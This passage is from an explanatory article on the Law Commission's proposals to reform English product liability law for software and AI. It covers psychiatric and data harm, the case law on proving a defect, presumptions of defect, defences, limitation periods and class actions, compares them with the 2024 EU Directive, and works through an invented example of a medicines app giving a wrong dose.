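Death and physical injury would remain covered. The Commission also proposes "a new framework for the compensation of psychiatric harm". The 1987 Act already defines personal injury to include impairment of a person's mental condition, but it is difficult to decide who can claim and for what.

To claim for mental harm in negligence, a person must have a recognised psychiatric illness, not just ordinary distress. Courts also restrict claims by people who become ill after seeing someone else hurt. In litigation over the 1989 Hillsborough football stadium disaster, the House of Lords required these claimants to have a close tie of love and affection with the victim and to have been present at the event or its immediate aftermath. Relatives who had watched the disaster on television lost their claims. It is not clear from the 1987 Act whether the same restrictions apply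 to claims under it, such as one by a parent who develops post-traumatic stress disorder after watching a kettle scald their child.

The rules on psychiatric harm developed mainly around sudden accidents. A teenager who develops an eating disorder after months on a social media platform has not witnessed an accident and may have no physical injury at first. The proposal on platform design therefore depends heavily on the proposal on psychiatric harm. If the new framework required a sudden event, most claims about addictive or harmful feeds would probably fail, even if the law treated the feeds as products.

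The 2024 EU Directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". That would include an eating disorder but exclude unhappiness or lost sleep that does not amount to a medical condition. A similar threshold would suit English law, which already uses one in negligence, and would limit the number of claims against platforms.

### Property and data

The Commission proposes compensation for damage to property that people use for both private and professional purposes. This could cover a laptop that a freelance designer uses for work on weekdays and for films at weekends, if a defective charger destroys it. Under the 1987 Act, the designer may recover nothing because the laptop is not mainly for private use.

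The EU rule excludes only property that people use exclusively for professional purposes, so it would still not cover the café's worktop. The Directive also removes the minimum loss that the 1985 directive set for property claims. The Commission does not list removing the British equivalent, the £275 threshold, among the key proposals.

The 1987 Act excludes damage to the defective product itself and to any larger product that a business supplied with the defective one inside it. This exclusion could have odd results for software. If a phone arrives with faulty software that ruins it, the owner has no claim under the Act for the phone. If the owner later downloads a faulty app that ruins the phone, the phone is separate property. The owner could then have a claim against the app's developer if software were treated as a product and the exclusion were left as it is.

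The proposals would also allow compensation for destroyed or corrupted data. For example, a faulty update to a backup program might delete family photographs while leaving the computer undamaged. The 1987 Act does not clearly treat the photographs as property. The 2024 EU Directive covers such a loss if the data are not for professional use, and compensation can include the cost of recovering or restoring them. If the owner can restore the photographs from another copy for free, there may be no financial loss to compensate.

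It is less clear how much a court should award for permanently lost photographs. They may have no market value, and most of the loss is sentimental. The Directive leaves compensation for non-material losses to national law, so it does not provide an answer for England and Wales.

### Financial loss and cyber breaches

The 1987 Act does not cover purely financial loss, and the Law Commission's key proposals do not include it among the new kinds of harm. If someone lost £5,000 on an investment because of a budgeting app's bad advice, they would probably still have to rely on contract, negligence or consumer law. The recitals to the 2024 EU Directive likewise state that pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim under it.

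This limit matters for the consultation on liability for cyber breaches that ministers promised in the October 2026 budget. The Commission's proposal on data would help if an attacker used a flaw in a program to wipe someone's files, but it would not obviously help if the attacker only copied them, because nothing would have been destroyed or corrupted. Data protection law already allows some claims for leaks of personal data, but those claims have their own requirements.

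Businesses would gain even less. If an attack through insecure software closes a factory for a week, the main losses are likely to be lost sales and system repairs. Nobody is injured, and any damaged property belongs to a business. The factory's owner might sue the software vendor for breach of contract, but the vendor's standard terms will often cap its liability. Ministers would need to go further than the Commission's key proposals to move more of that cost to software vendors.

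## How a defect would be proved and a claim defended

If the law treated software as a product, a claimant would still have to prove that the software was defective, and judges have disagreed about what "defective" means even for physical products.

### The present test of defect

The Act requires products to be as safe as people generally are "entitled" to expect, so a court decides the standard. Patients might hope for a medicine with no side effects, but the law does not entitle them to one.

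In A v National Blood Authority (2001), 114 people sued after catching hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. Mr Justice Burton still held that the infected blood was defective. Nobody had warned the public, so people were entitled to expect clean blood. He refused to consider whether the authority could have avoided the infections, because that would have brought negligence back into a strict liability claim. He also distinguished standard products, which are as the producer intended, from non-standard ones such as an infected bag, and defects are easier to establish in the non-standard ones.

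Mr Justice Hickinbottom took a different approach in Wilkes v DePuy (2016), an unsuccessful claim over an artificial hip whose steel stem broke about three years after surgery. He thought the distinction between standard and non-standard products unhelpful. In his view, a court could weigh a product's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was practicable, whether the product met regulatory standards, and what warnings the surgeon had received.

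Gee v DePuy (2018) was a group claim by more than 300 people with metal-on-metal hip implants, which shed tiny particles that damage tissue in some patients. Mrs Justice Andrews broadly followed Wilkes. She held that shedding metal was not itself a defect, since all such hips do it. The claimants had to prove that DePuy's hip was materially more likely to fail within ten years than hips made of other materials, and they could not. She also accepted that a court may use evidence that emerged after supply to decide how safe the product actually was.

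The Supreme Court considered another metal hip in Hastings v Finsbury (2022), a Scottish appeal. The claimant's figures suggested a high failure rate, but the court upheld a finding that, after closer statistical analysis, they were too weak to prove a defect. The two sides agreed on the legal test, so the court did not have to choose between the approaches in the earlier cases. A, Wilkes and Gee are all High Court decisions, and a later High Court judge may depart from any of them. The Law Commission says claims are difficult partly because it is unclear what courts should consider.

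Claimants do have one useful rule from Ide v ATB Sales (2008), in which a mountain bike's handlebar snapped and the rider was injured. The importer argued that the handlebar broke because the rider fell. The trial judge rejected that explanation and found the handlebar defective, and the Court of Appeal held that the rider did not have to prove exactly what was wrong with it. If courts applied the same rule to software, a claimant would not always need to find the faulty line of code.

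### Why the test is hard to apply to AI

The hip cases depended on comparing one product with others. A court could compare an AI system that gives medical advice with a doctor, a printed leaflet, an older program or a rival model. The choice of comparison could decide the case, because a system might make fewer mistakes than doctors overall and still make some that no doctor would. The claimants in Gee and Hastings also had years of surgical records, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months, before anyone has collected comparable figures.

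Burton's distinction between standard and non-standard products is also hard to apply to AI models. Every user may have the same model, which suggests a standard product. But many models generate their words partly at random, so one copy can answer a question correctly many times and then get it wrong. A court could treat the wrong answer like an infected bag of blood, which would be much better for claimants, or it could treat occasional errors as a known property of the whole product, like the metal particles in Gee.

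Developers would probably rely on their warnings. Burton's reasoning depended on the public's ignorance of the risk, and chatbot companies routinely tell users that their systems make mistakes. These warnings should carry some weight for a general chatbot, but less for an app whose maker advertises it as a guide to medicines, because the Act also makes marketing and expected use relevant.

A further difficulty is that AI systems act. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that AI products show "behavior", whereas traditional products have static conditions (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026). Negligence law has standards for the behaviour of people and companies, but product liability has none for the behaviour of products.

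A system's behaviour may also change after it is supplied. Under the 1987 Act, the safety people can expect depends on the time when the producer supplied the product, and the producer has a defence if the defect did not exist then. If a system learns something dangerous a year later, the producer can argue that it was safe when supplied. The claimant can answer that the system was defective from the start because it was capable of learning dangerous things. That argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for a developer's later update, which may introduce an error that the original program had no tendency to make.

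### The proposed framework for defect

The Commission proposes to replace this uncertainty with "a clearer and more structured framework" for deciding what is defective. Its list of key proposals does not name the factors that courts would consider. The 2024 EU Directive gives an idea of what a longer statutory list can contain. Besides familiar matters such as instructions and foreseeable use, courts applying the Directive must consider:

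- the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or gain new features after release
- the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it
- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity
- any recall or other intervention by a regulator
- the needs of the particular group for whom the product is intended.

Under the Directive, if the manufacturer keeps control of a product after release, the court considers the safety people could expect up to the moment that control ends.

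A list of this kind would make arguments about AI easier to organise, but it would not settle whether the comparator should be a doctor or a rival model. It also might not resolve the disagreement between A and Wilkes. To resolve that, Parliament would have to state whether a producer's inability to avoid a risk is relevant.

### The presumption of defect and risk-sharing

The Commission proposes "a rebuttable presumption of defect and a risk-sharing mechanism", both of which would apply only where there are "exceptional evidential difficulties".

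A rebuttable presumption changes who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Normally the claimant must show that a defect is more likely than not, so if the court cannot tell, the claim fails. With the presumption, the case would probably go as follows:

1. The claimant persuades the court that proving the defect involves exceptional difficulties.
2. The court presumes that the product was defective.
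3. The defendant tries to rebut the presumption by proving that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. An AI developer might rely on test results, records of the system's outputs, or an experiment that recreates the incident.
4. If the defendant fails, the claimant has established a defect but must still prove the other parts of the claim, including that the defect caused the damage.

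Large AI models are routinely hard to explain, so the number of AI claims that qualify for the presumption depends largely on what "exceptional" means. Many might qualify if it means unusual among product claims generally, but few would if it means unusual even among claims about AI. Unless a claimant needs some evidence of a defect before the presumption applies, a company could have to disprove a defect merely because its product was complicated.

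The presumption, as the Commission words it, covers defect but not causation. Someone who became ill after using a health app might therefore benefit from the presumption and still lose, because the illness could have had another cause.

The list of key proposals does not explain how the risk-sharing mechanism would divide a loss. English civil courts normally award everything or nothing. On a £100,000 claim, the claimant receives the full amount if the court puts the chance of a defect at 60%, and nothing if it puts the chance at 40%. One way to share the risk would be to award £40,000 in the second case. Another would be to let a defendant accept the presumption in return for paying only part of the damages, which would spare both sides a trial about how a model works internally.

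The House of Lords divided liability in this way in Barker v Corus (2006), holding that employers who had exposed workers to asbestos should each pay only in proportion to the risk they had created. Parliament reversed that result for mesothelioma within months, because workers whose former employers had gone out of business would have lost part of their compensation. A similar mechanism for defective products would allow more claimants to receive something, but some might receive less than their full loss.

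### How the European rules on proof differ

The 2024 EU Directive leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but eases it in several ways. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present technical material in a form that people can understand, which matters because software logs can run to several million lines.

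Article 10 of the Directive requires a court to presume a defect in three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements
- the product causes damage through an obvious malfunction.

The safety requirements must be meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the malfunction must happen in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances. Under a separate rule, the court must presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a type that such a defect typically causes.

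The Directive also has a presumption for complex cases, which is the closest of its presumptions to the Commission's proposal. It applies if the claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving the case despite disclosure, and shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. Henderson Chambers' *Proposed defective products directive* (2022), a barristers' briefing on the original draft, described the rule as reversing the burden of proof. That slightly overstates the adopted text, because complexity alone is not enough. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

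The older European law left less room for such rules. In 2017 the Court of Justice considered a French claim that a hepatitis B vaccine had caused multiple sclerosis. It held that judges could infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, but that the 1985 directive did not allow an automatic presumption based on a fixed set of facts. Parliament no longer has to follow that limit.

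The Commission's key proposals include no new duty of disclosure. English courts already order both sides to disclose documents once a claim begins, and can sometimes order disclosure earlier. But a person who applies for early disclosure normally pays the other side's costs of the application, which seriously deters someone who wants to inspect an AI company's records before deciding whether to sue. The EU rule, under which courts presume a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence, would be a useful addition because an AI developer usually holds most of the evidence.

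### Defences for software that changes

The Commission would keep the existing defences but update them so that they "continue to work effectively" for digital products. The defence that a defect did not exist at the time of supply most obviously needs attention. Applied literally to an app, it could protect a developer from liability for every error the developer introduced in an update. Under the 2024 EU Directive, a manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or a substantial modification within its control, or if it failed to supply an update needed for safety.

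The Law Commission opposed a development risks defence in its 1977 report, arguing that it would leave injured people to bear the losses from unknown risks. Parliament included the defence in the 1987 Act, and the Commission now proposes to keep it.

The Act's version of the defence depends on what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to discover. The European Commission argued that this was too generous to producers because it seemed to measure them against their own industry. The Court of Justice rejected the challenge in 1997 because no British court had yet read the Act that way. It said the test is objective and includes the most advanced knowledge, if that knowledge was accessible. An AI developer therefore could not defend itself by showing that its competitors had missed the same problem. But a rival company's unpublished research might not count as accessible.

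The blood case limits the defence further, because Burton held that it was unavailable once the risk of infected blood was known, even though nobody could identify the infected bags. The same reasoning would defeat most claims by chatbot companies that they could not have predicted a particular false answer, since developers know that chatbots produce false answers. The defence would be more likely to succeed if a model harmed someone through a type of behaviour that no researcher had seen before.

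The date of the relevant knowledge also matters. If it remains the date of first supply, a developer that releases an app in 2028 could rely on the science of 2028 even after researchers discover a danger in 2029. The Directive extends the period for as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control. That seems fairer for software, because the developer can respond to the discovery with an update. It would be harsher for small firms, which would have to keep up with research on every product they still maintain.

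### The long-stop

At present a claimant has three years to sue, usually from the date of the damage or from when they knew enough to bring a claim. The ten-year long-stop in section 11A(3) of the Limitation Act 1980 overrides this and can end the right to claim before the injury has appeared.

The Commission proposes that a substantial modification by a producer should restart the ten-year limit, and that the limit should rise to 25 years for latent harm, meaning harm that stays hidden for a long time. For example, if an AI system wrongly cleared a scan, the patient might not learn of a slow-growing tumour until the ten years had passed.

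Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that the EU's 25-year limit applies to latent personal injury. The Commission's phrase "latent harm" could be wider, although the Commission may not intend a difference. An article in the same guide supports 25 years from the claimants' side, arguing that the present rule weakens their bargaining position because defendants can rely on the time limit instead of answering the allegation of a defect. It adds that the rule can end group claims before they gain momentum. The article calls 25 years "a measured reform" because a final limit would remain.

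Under the longer period, a developer defending a claim in 2050 about advice given in 2028 might need the original model, the computing equipment to run it and the user's conversation. Data protection law may require the developer to delete the conversation much sooner. The restart rule is also hard to apply to a product that changes every few weeks. Fixing a button should not restart the clock, but replacing the underlying model probably should. If a developer replaces the model every year, the clock for the current app might never get close to the long-stop.

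### An invented example: the wrong dose

In this invented example, a woman with arthritis downloads an AI app in January 2028 that answers questions about medicines. Her doctor has prescribed methotrexate, which people with arthritis usually take once a week, and the app tells her so. In March 2030 the developer replaces the app's model in an update, and the new version tells her to take the weekly dose every day. She does, and goes to hospital with damaged bone marrow. Another update corrects the error before her solicitor writes to the developer.

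Under the present law, she must first persuade the court that a downloaded app is a product. If she succeeds, the developer will say that the app was safe in January 2028 and that the defect did not exist when the developer supplied it. She could reply that the update was a new product with its own date of supply, but the 1987 Act does not make clear whether it was.

If she overcomes that problem and has a screenshot of the answer, the rest of her claim is fairly strong. People are entitled to expect a medicines app not to recommend a dangerous overdose, and under Ide she need not explain why the model did so. The development risks defence should fail because wrong answers are a known risk. The developer could point to a warning to check with a doctor, and the court might reduce her damages if the box was clearly labelled "weekly".

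Without a screenshot, she would have difficulty proving the defect. The current app gives the right answer, and the developer may be the only one with a record of the old version.

Under the proposals, the app would be a product and the download would be a supply. An updated defence would presumably stop the developer from relying on the app's condition in 2028. If the new model were a substantial modification, the ten-year period would run from March 2030 instead of January 2028. The 25-year period would be irrelevant because her injury appeared at once.

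Access to the developer's records would help this claimant more than a presumption that the model was defective. If she has a screenshot, she hardly needs the presumption. Without one, the court might presume that the March 2030 version was defective, but she would still have to prove that it told her to take the drug daily and that she relied on it. Her own evidence might be enough if the judge believed her. Under the EU rules, she could also ask for the developer's logs, and the court would presume a defect if the developer failed to produce them.

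### The dispute over the burden of proof

Businesses fear that making claims easier would be expensive. Freshfields reports in *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project* (2025) that it told the Commission "overly dramatic, pro-claimant reforms" would burden businesses and make the UK less attractive for investment and innovation. A presumption of defect is the proposal most open to this objection. A developer that cannot explain its own model may be unable to rebut the presumption, and might settle weak claims to avoid the cost of trying. Insurers would have little past data for setting premiums.

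The argument about investment is weaker for companies that also sell in the EU, since they will have to follow similar rules there anyway. It is stronger for a start-up that sells only in Britain, which would face new liability without having prepared for the European rules. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers argued in response to an earlier consultation that a separate British regime would itself burden businesses and consumers.

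The argument for consumers is that strict liability has not made claims simple. The claimants lost in Wilkes, Gee and Hastings, although the hip implants were physical products that experts could examine. The cases show how much evidence a claimant can need, and few people injured by an app could pay for that kind of investigation. The defeats do not prove that the law is unfair, since the hips may not have been defective. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, lists liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI. It also lists mandatory incident reporting, which could give claimants evidence of earlier failures.

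The Commission says its proposals would give consumers a straightforward route to compensation and businesses the legal certainty to manage their risks. Clearer definitions could do both, but the burden of proof determines which side bears the loss when nobody can establish what happened. The Commission has chosen a compromise by limiting the presumption to exceptional cases and adding a way to share the risk. Consultees cannot judge how much each side would give up without knowing how often courts would find a case exceptional.

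A small claim would not be worth bringing alone, even with a generous presumption. A faulty update might delete £300 worth of data from each of a million computers, and an expert's report would cost far more than any one owner could recover. On 20 April 2026 the Law Commission announced a separate project on consumer class actions, in which one case can decide many people's claims. Crown Office Chambers' *How will the Law Commission's consumer class actions project alter the litigation* (2026) identifies the low value of individual claims as a key challenge, along with the statistical evidence needed to show that a widely sold product is substandard.

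The main choice is between opt-in and opt-out claims. The claimants in Gee had to join the litigation individually. An opt-out claim includes everyone affected unless they choose to leave, but it is currently available only for competition claims. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers wants to extend it to defective products. Businesses worry about speculative claims, and Mondaq's *The Law Commission of England & Wales announces a review* raises the possibility of additional safeguards. The Commission's initial questionnaire closed on 30 October 2026, and a consultation paper will follow.
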